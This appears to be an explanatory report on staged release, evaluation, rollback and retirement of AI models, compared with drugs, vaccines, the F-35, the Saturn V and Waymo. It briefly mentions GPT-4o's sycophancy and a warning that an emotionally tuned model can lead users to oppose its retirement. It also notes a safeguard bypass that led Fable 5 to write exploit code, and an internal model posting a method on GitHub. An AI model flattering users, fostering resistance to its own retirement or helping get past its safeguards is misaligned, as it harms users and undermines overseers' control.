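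The pilot review produced a 61-page report for OpenAI, but the public received only the summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous so far, although they exclude customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over this, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

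Fear of helping rivals still limits disclosure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

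Evaluators also need to be financially independent of the company. Anthropic is directly paying Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

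On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. Transluce may see only models and documents that OpenAI has approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but said the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

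Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

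## Withdrawing or replacing a released model

Some faults will get past every test and outside evaluator, so a developer also needs a way to take back a model that people already use. The developer may return everyone to the earlier version or withdraw the model altogether. It will also eventually retire models that have nothing wrong with them.

### What a rollback requires

A developer can return users to an earlier model only if that model is still running, with enough computers to serve everyone who returns. Suppose a developer has moved 90 per cent of its traffic to a new model and kept only enough computers on the old one for the other 10 per cent. If it sends everyone back at once, the old model receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Microsoft faced a similar problem in November 2026, when a network failure took down Outlook, Teams and Copilot. Its engineers debated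 turning off other services so that a rush of demand wouldn't bring the recovering systems down again, according to Weise's *Inside Microsoft’s rush to get back online after a Global Outage*. Microsoft then restored service in steps, checking that it was stable at each one.

It can also be hard to know which change to reverse. Arab News' *The Microsoft global outage* reports that the fault came from an earlier upgrade but surfaced only after a more recent change. Undoing the recent change might have stopped the failure without fixing the fault.

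The old version must also work with data and tools that have changed since it was replaced. If the new model can read 500 pages at a time and the old one only 200, some conversations that began with the new model will be too long for the old one. A developer can find such problems early by returning a few users to the old version as a drill.

Finally, someone must have the authority to order a rollback at any hour, and a rule for when to use it. Suppose a suspected fault is real with probability *p* and would do damage *h* each day, while going back to the old version costs users *c* a day in lost benefits. Rolling back is worthwhile when:

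*p* × *h* > *c*

If *h* is 1,000 and *c* is 50, the developer should roll back as soon as it thinks the fault is more than 5 per cent likely. It should be slower to act if the rollback would break customers' products.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback stops the new model from doing more harm but does not undo what it has already done. If the company knows which files an agent changed, it can restore them from backups. No one can take back an email that a customer has read, or a method that others have copied, like the one that OpenAI's internal model posted on GitHub.

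Developers and customers can make more of these effects reversible by recording which model version took each action and delaying actions that are hard to undo. If an agent makes 50 payments an hour and staff notice a fault after three hours, a one-hour delay lets them cancel the last 50 of the 150 payments.

Habits are harder to reverse, because people adapt their work to a particular model and sometimes become attached to it. OpenAI faced this problem when it replaced GPT-4o.

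### The replacement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users began protesting within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

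In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13 per cent described depending on GPT-4o for work, about 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it, and 6 per cent described both. One user called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business".

Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest about rights. The study can't establish this, because it only measured whether the same posts used both kinds of language. The posts also came from just 381 accounts, all of which had used a protest hashtag, so the percentages don't describe GPT-4o's users in general. Still, the complaints about choice suggest that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by keeping both models available for a few months.

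Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in the assistants they had set up for particular tasks (Custom GPTs), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

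OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. It would also mean 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure doesn't show how much those people relied on the model.

There were good reasons not to keep GPT-4o indefinitely. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that each extra model needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring. GPT-4o was also more sycophantic than its successors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. That may be true of some users, but a company could use the same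 argument to dismiss someone whose business depended on the model. Users' attachment is also a reason to retire such a model slowly, because abrupt removal is likely to hurt the most attached users most.

OpenAI had already found a way to limit the harm without removing the model. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. This kept GPT-4o available for other work, but people who chose it didn't always get it. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users objected both to losing the model and to changes in it while it was still in service.

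### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after the release, with a few hours' warning at most. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told US officials on Thursday 11 June that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

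| Friday 12 June, US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1 pm | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic received an export control order |
| 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stopped answering requests through the API |

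The last time comes from Willison (2026), who ran a script that greeted the model about once a minute until it failed.

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Steptoe explains that under American rules, giving a foreign national access inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

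The evidence behind the order looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

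A short pause could make sense even on weak evidence, because a broader bypass of the safeguards would have exposed Mythos's abilities. A suspension of more than two weeks is harder to defend when the method gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic already had a replacement running, because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's filters blocked. After the order, new sessions in Anthropic's own products used Opus or the customer's default model, while sessions already running on Fable ended with an error, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). API requests failed with a message recommending Opus 4.8, so developers had to change their code.

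Companies that had built Fable into their products had to withdraw it too. GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several developers, on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June. Copilot's users could still choose other Claude models, but these were not always good enough. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had to stop a project because Opus was much less accurate on it. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A company that depends on one model would do well to test a substitute in advance, preferably one from another developer.

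Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened the model to users worldwide the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

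Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Subscribers' plans initially included Fable only until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

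### Fixed versions and notice

Customers of an API can avoid some surprises by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated model instead of whichever one is current. For example, "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a fixed version of GPT-4o, while "chatgpt-4o-latest" gave developers the updated model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026. Wu found that OpenAI had never offered a dated version of the updated model, so a company that had built its product on it could not keep it by pinning.

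Pinning a model also doesn't necessarily freeze the filters around it. Fable 5 kept the same name after the suspension, but its filters blocked different requests than before.

When a developer retires a model, customers need time to move to its replacement, and both models should be available during that time so that customers can compare them. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes such an overlap, in which organisations can switch on selected older models for a limited period. Companies vary widely in how much notice they give.

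| Company and service | Model | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GitHub, Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 March 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 36 days |
| GitHub, Copilot | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 32 days |
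| OpenAI, API | GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | January 2027 | 3 months |

A company can also retire a model from some functions before others. In June, GitHub removed GPT-5.2 from most of Copilot but kept it in Copilot's code review tool (*GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated*, 2026).

Developers also differ in how they handle requests for a model they have withdrawn. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, while Anthropic returned an error for Fable 5 in June, though that was an emergency rather than an ordinary retirement. A film recommendation service would probably prefer the redirect, but a program that checks drug doses should stop rather than run on an untested model. It would therefore be best to let customers choose in advance.

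When an old model has a known fault, pinned versions and long notice periods expose people to it for longer. Suppose the fault harms 20 people a month while everyone uses the old version, and customers move to a corrected one at a steady rate over the notice period. With six months' notice, the average customer keeps the fault for three months, and 60 people are harmed. With one month's notice, 10 are harmed. The shorter period is better unless rushing the move harms more than 50 additional people, for example because customers skip their own tests.

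Long notice is better suited to retiring a model routinely than to withdrawing one with a serious fault. Old models may also have weaker safeguards, and an attacker can choose whichever available version is easiest to misuse. A developer can strengthen the filters around an old model without replacing it, but should first tell customers who pinned that version to avoid surprises.

### Why open weights allow no rollback

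A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't switch off copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. It can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep running the old one, share it, or train it further to remove its refusals. A licence may give the developer a legal claim against someone who misuses the model, but it doesn't delete the copy. (This permanence also protects customers. A company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't lose it when the developer retires it or shuts down its own service.)

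A trial is therefore worth more before a developer publishes weights than before a release it can reverse. In the earlier example, a perfect one-month trial raised the expected value of a release from 90 to 104.3, assuming that a later withdrawal would prevent none of the damage, as with open weights. If the developer hosts the model instead, and a quick rollback would prevent 90 per cent of the damage, the expected damage falls from 30 to 3. Immediate release is then worth about 111, even if a flawed product brings no benefits before its withdrawal, which is more than the 104.3 expected with the trial.

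The developer can still release the model in stages before publishing the weights. It can offer the model on its own servers first, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or give the weights to a few vetted testers, though a tester might leak them.

A hosted preview reveals faults in ordinary use, but not what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. To learn that, the developer itself has to remove the refusals from a copy and test what the copy can do with the best available tools. The developer should also leave a safety margin, because people may still be running the same weights years later with better tools.

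## Staged introduction in medicine, weapons, spaceflight and driverless cars

Drug companies, air forces and space agencies introduced dangerous products in stages long before AI developers did. Their records show what each stage could reveal, who decided to proceed, what they missed, and whether they could reverse the step. Many of the best-known cases are failures, so they are more useful for learning how staging goes wrong than for estimating how often it works.

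### The phases of a drug trial

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials, each with more people than the last, before it can go on sale. A fourth phase follows approval.

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main purpose | If nobody suffers a given harm, its rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find a safe dose | 1 in 33 |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug works and find common side effects | 1 in 100 |
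| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | 1 in 1,000 |
| IV | Thousands or more, after approval | Look for rare and delayed harm | Depends on how many people researchers follow |

(The last column applies the rule of three to the largest usual group, using 300 for phase II.)

In the United States, the last stage is the FDA's review of the evidence, and the company can't sell the drug without the agency's approval. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase I fail at one of the stages and never reach the market.

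Trials still miss some harms. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, about 4 per cent of new drugs later leave the market because of serious side effects that did not show up in trials. A phase III trial may be too small to reveal a rare harm or too short to reveal a slow one. *Getting It Right* describes pressure on companies to measure a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, because this makes trials smaller and quicker. OpenAI also relied on a substitute measure when it judged GPT-4o by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

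### The Cutter vaccine, 1955

In 1954, more than 400,000 American children received Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in a field trial. Manufacturers made the vaccine by inactivating poliovirus with formaldehyde. In April 1955, researchers announced that it worked, and the US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*. Cutter Laboratories in California was one of the licensed companies.

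Two of Cutter's batches contained live virus. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports that 120,000 doses were affected, and that 51 of the vaccinated children were permanently paralysed and five died. The children also infected people around them, of whom 113 were paralysed and five died. More than two thirds of the people paralysed had never received the vaccine. One account gives 40,000 milder cases and another 70,000, while *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* counts 220,000 infections in all.

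The trial had shown that the vaccine was safe and effective when made by the trial's suppliers, but not that other factories could reliably inactivate the virus in every large batch. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's history of the disaster, lists several causes, including an inactivation process that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

The batches had passed the mandatory safety tests, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*. Testing a sample can easily miss a thinly spread contaminant. Suppose a 200-litre batch contains one live virus particle per litre, and the factory tests half a litre. The chance that the sample contains no live virus is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. If each dose is one millilitre, about 200 doses from the batch would contain live virus.

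A gradual rollout from each new factory would probably have exposed the fault. About 1 in 2,350 children who received Cutter's contaminated doses was paralysed. If Cutter had sent out only 10,000 of those doses and waited three weeks, about four children would have developed paralysis, and the chance of at least one case would have been 99 per cent. But waiting would also have delayed protection for other children, and parents wanted it before summer, when polio spread most.

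The government could halt vaccinations and recall unused doses, but nobody could remove the virus from children who had already received it or from the people they had infected. The disaster led to the modern American rules for making vaccines, which require production to be tested separately, however well a vaccine did in its trial.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller from the drug company Merck, meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

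The first strong warning came from the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that Merck submitted the results to the FDA in June 2000. About 0.5 per cent of the Vioxx group (roughly 20 people) had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group (roughly 4 people).

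*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that the trial could not settle whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them, because it had no placebo group. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that naproxen protected the heart. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 per cent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does, so their explanation should have been hard to accept without another trial.

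Outside scientists urged the FDA to request more safety trials of Vioxx, but the agency only required Merck to add precautions to the drug's label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. From April 2002, the label warned of heart attacks and strokes. Merck controlled much of the evidence. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents from lawsuits against the company, says a published report on another Merck trial of Vioxx left out some of the deaths.

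Merck withdrew Vioxx more than four years after VIGOR, because of a trial that was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 patients and ran long enough to detect a harm that emerged after 18 months of treatment. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 blood-clot events, such as heart attacks, in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group.

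The number of people Vioxx harmed is uncertain. *Early Identification* multiplies the trial's excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients by 80 million users, which gives about 1.3 million. That figure is probably too high, because many users took the drug for only a few weeks. Another estimate is that Vioxx caused up to 120,000 heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

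Reports from doctors and patients were unlikely to reveal the harm. They miss more than 90 per cent of serious reactions, and a doctor who sees an older patient with a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Hospital records might have revealed it sooner. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose sharply within eight months of the launch and closely followed prescriptions for Vioxx and a similar drug, while stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not. The researchers already knew what to look for, and two trends that rise together don't prove that one caused the other. But a signal like this in 2000 would have been a good reason to order a placebo trial.

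The release of Vioxx was easy to reverse because patients could stop taking the drug at any time. But it stayed on the market until the harm had become hard to dispute, and withdrawing it could not undo the damage to patients' hearts.

### The F-35 and production before the end of testing

The Pentagon often buys a new weapon in small numbers before it has finished testing it. This stage, low-rate initial production, supplies aircraft for the tests and lets the factory train workers and correct its tools. Full-rate production should follow once the weapon has shown acceptable performance and reliability, as GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) explains. (GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

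When production overlaps with development, the armed forces get aircraft sooner. But if testing reveals a fault, someone has to repair every aircraft the factory has already built:

retrofit cost = aircraft built per year × years until the fix × cost per aircraft

Suppose engineers take three years to find and fix a fault, and the repair costs $3 million per aircraft. The retrofit would cost $360 million at a production rate of 40 aircraft a year and almost $1.4 billion at 152 a year.

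The F-35 fighter reached the higher of these rates during its low-rate stage. GAO warned in 2022 that the programme was years behind in development while the Pentagon kept buying up to 152 aircraft a year, according to Defense One (2022). GAO said each aircraft bought before operational testing ended raised the risk of higher retrofit costs. One cause of the delay was trouble with the simulators that testers needed for the final combat trials.

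The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, but contractors had already been building the aircraft at nearly that rate for several years (The Washington Times, 2024). The approval requirement had therefore done little to limit the number of aircraft that might need repairs. GAO could point this out, but only the Pentagon and Congress could slow the purchases.

The same problem returned with TR-3, an upgrade to the jets' computer hardware and software. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was building jets with the new hardware while the software was still in testing. Testing delays held up deliveries for a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. In 2025, Lockheed planned to deliver the first combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026, three years late.

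| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| F-35s delivered | 142 | 110 |
| Delivered late | 22 | 110 |
| Average delay | 16 days | 238 days |

Shortages of parts also delayed the jets, so these GAO figures, reported by Air Force Times (2025), don't measure the effect of overlap alone. TR-3 is the basis for a larger set of improvements called Block 4. The Pentagon has cut Block 4 back, and Defense One (2025) reports that even the smaller version won't be complete until 2031, five years after the whole package was originally due.

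The Pentagon can usually reverse a mistake with the F-35 by replacing the faulty part. But an aircraft under repair can't fly missions, and repairs compete with new production for parts and workers. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, though that figure also depends on ordinary maintenance.

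### The first flight of the Saturn V

NASA abandoned step-by-step testing for the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. The original plan was to add one working stage at a time over the first three flights and put a crew on the seventh, according to *Original Apollo Saturn V Test Program*, a forum post. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, dropped this plan in a memo of 31 October 1963, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963). He told NASA to fly the complete rocket and spacecraft from the start, with two or three flights before the first one with a crew.

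Mueller wanted to avoid what he called "dead-end" tests, which used parts or combinations that would never fly on a real mission. He had worked on missile programmes that tested all stages together, and thought doing the same would save NASA months and a lot of money.

A simple calculation shows why his method could teach engineers more per flight. Suppose each of three new stages has a 90 per cent chance of working. A flight with only the first stage live tests one stage. A complete rocket always tests the first stage, tests the second if the first works, and tests the third if both work:

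1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 stages per flight on average

Even if each stage had only a 50 per cent chance of working, each launch would test an average of 1.75 stages. The disadvantage is that a failure of the first stage also destroys the other two.

Rocket engineers at NASA's Marshall centre had another objection. Wernher von Braun, who led the centre, recalled in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that they had learned the hard way not to make more than one major change between flights. Several changes at once would make a failure harder to trace, as with a large batch of software changes. His team took its objections to NASA's associate administrator, Robert Seamans, who told them to talk to Mueller, according to Air & Space's *A&S Interview*.

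NASA reduced the risk in two ways. First, it tested the rocket on the ground. Engineers fired each stage's engines while the stage was clamped to a test stand, and the assembled rocket then spent more than two months on the launch pad for further tests, including a full countdown rehearsal. Second, NASA planned 4,098 measurements during the flight, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*, so that engineers could trace a fault even though everything was new.

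The first Saturn V flew successfully, without a crew, on 9 November 1967. One success is very weak evidence of reliability, because by the calculation behind the rule of three it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, and the third stage's engine didn't restart. Engineers traced the engine trouble to fuel lines that broke under vibration. In ground tests, moisture and air had frozen or condensed on the cold lines and damped the vibration, which could not happen in the near vacuum of space.

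NASA corrected these faults and sent a crew around the Moon on the third Saturn V in December 1968. Mueller said he spent about four months that summer on the question before he was comfortable with the decision. The sixth Saturn V carried Apollo 11 to the first landing in July 1969. If the first crew had had to wait for the seventh rocket, NASA would have needed four more flights before the landing. Even at NASA's fastest pace, about one flight every ten weeks, the landing would have slipped to the spring of 1970, after President Kennedy's deadline at the end of the decade.

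All-up testing doesn't show that a developer can safely skip stages in a release, because the first Saturn V flew without a crew. If it had exploded, NASA would have lost an expensive rocket and could have gone back to testing one stage at a time. The closest equivalent in AI is to test the complete system, with all its tools and permissions, in isolation, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that the isolation has to work.

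### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo have released their driverless taxi software in stages defined by place, time, speed and weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, and a second state agency authorises passenger service. In 2021, the DMV let Cruise charge for driverless service in parts of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service*. Each company had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied they were safe, so the state relied heavily on the companies' own judgement.

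In August 2023, California let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was also expanding quickly to other cities. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the taxis in December 2024.

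Cruise grew faster than Waymo, but that does not necessarily explain why Cruise failed and Waymo succeeded. The collision happened in the city Cruise knew best, so expansion elsewhere did not cause it. A company can also drive millions of miles without ever having a pedestrian trapped under one of its cars. However, the speed of expansion affected how many people might encounter the fault before Cruise found it.

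Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and ran in five cities by November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It then expanded faster and was in 15 metropolitan areas a year later. Waymo was slower to add freeways. California approved freeway service in early 2024, but Waymo told the Washington Post it had "no immediate plans" to offer it, as The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports. It began public rides on California's freeways only in November 2025.

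| 2026 | What happened on the freeways |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had entered construction zones |
| June | It recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 such incidents |
| July | It resumed freeway rides |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo restricted where its cars could drive |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered a closed area |
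| 11 November | The DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, with a permanent repair still in development |

The October and November counts come from the recall filing, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* summarises it. None of these eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. The DMV acted anyway because construction crews were working in the closed lanes and earlier repairs had not solved the problem. Before the ban can end, Waymo has to show that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Because freeways were a separate stage, Waymo could withdraw from them without stopping its service on ordinary streets.

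Waymo has published how it decides whether a release is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company sets performance criteria before it launches new software or expands where it operates. If the system doesn't meet them, Waymo delays the step and fixes the critical faults. It approves the release when it decides that the cars would create no "unreasonable risks to safety", a standard that leaves a lot to its own judgement. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company describes running each candidate version through simulated situations and comparing the resulting collisions and serious injuries with its acceptance criteria. A car that drives into an empty closed lane could pass this kind of test because it hits nothing.

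Most of the evidence on Waymo's crashes is favourable. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury (95 per cent confidence interval, 77 to 88) and 90 per cent fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78 to 100). The comparison adjusts for Waymo driving more in dense areas and late at night, when people crash more often. Waymo conducted the study, but the crash records come from federally required reports. Waymo says in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) that its two new studies of time and location have passed peer review.

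Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. They imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison. American drivers have roughly one fatality per 80 million miles, which would be only three or four over that distance. The human figures leave out freeways, so Waymo and the DMV couldn't have known from a very good record on city streets how the cars would do in a freeway construction zone.

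Waymo's other recalls show that it can change its cars quickly but that repairing them is hard. On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi drove into a flooded road. Waymo sent a temporary fix to all 3,791 affected cars that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In November 2025, Waymo released an update to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least five more violations afterwards, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

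### What carries over to AI models

Evidence about a drug adds up over time because the drug stays the same. A Vioxx tablet from 2004 had the same active ingredient as one from 1999, so the results of a trial that took years could still apply to what patients were taking. The heart risk emerged after 18 months of treatment. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about nine newer leading models in that time. Drug-style phases would therefore suit a frontier model only if its developer were willing to leave it unchanged for much longer. The FDA's change control plans are meant to solve this problem for medical software, but they only work if the maker can list the changes in advance.

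Waymo also changes its software, and its 271 million miles cover many versions. The average over those miles is good evidence about the newest version only if each update is modest and passes the same tests as the one before. A new AI model usually differs more from its predecessor, so its developer should be more cautious about combining old and new records.

Developers often put the same model weights into different products, and success in one product doesn't prove that another is safe. Fable and Mythos share a model but have different filters, and an agent with access to a bank account can do damage that a chat window can't. The 1954 trial likewise provided little evidence about Cutter's factory. Cutter's mistake has no exact equivalent in AI, though, because a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original.

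Crashes and paralysis are also easier to count than most harms from AI, but the counts need to be compared with the amount of use. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). For driverless cars in general, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a slight rise in the number of incidents and a slight fall in the rate per mile, though either change could have been due to chance.

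AI developers could publish the number of serious incidents per million conversations or agent tasks. This would work fairly well for unauthorised payments or deleted files, but less well for delusions or dependence, which, like heart attacks, also happen to people who never used the product. The Vioxx case suggests measuring these harms with both long trials that have a comparison group and data from outside the company, such as hospital admissions. A conversation is also a less consistent unit than a mile, because one conversation may be a spelling check and another a week of agent work.

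AI could have an independent regulator without any of these technical changes, but examples from the four industries suggest that the regulator needs both authority and information. The FDA had the power to withdraw its approval of Vioxx but never used it, and Merck took the drug off the market itself. GAO understood the F-35's problem but could not stop the purchases. California's DMV had both the authority and the information it needed, and it banned Waymo from freeways within a week of the November incidents while leaving its street service alone. The US government had no permit system for AI models in June 2026, so every customer lost access to two whole models under its order against Fable.

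Physical products also spread slowly, even without a plan to slow them. Waymo needed cars, depots and permits before it could enter another city, which limited how many people a fault could reach. An AI developer can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, so it has to create this delay on purpose. Software in physical products also spreads quickly unless its developer delays it, as CrowdStrike's faulty file and Waymo's one-day fleet update show. People who want to misuse a model also study it for weaknesses, unlike a virus or a construction zone. A first stage without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a vaccine.

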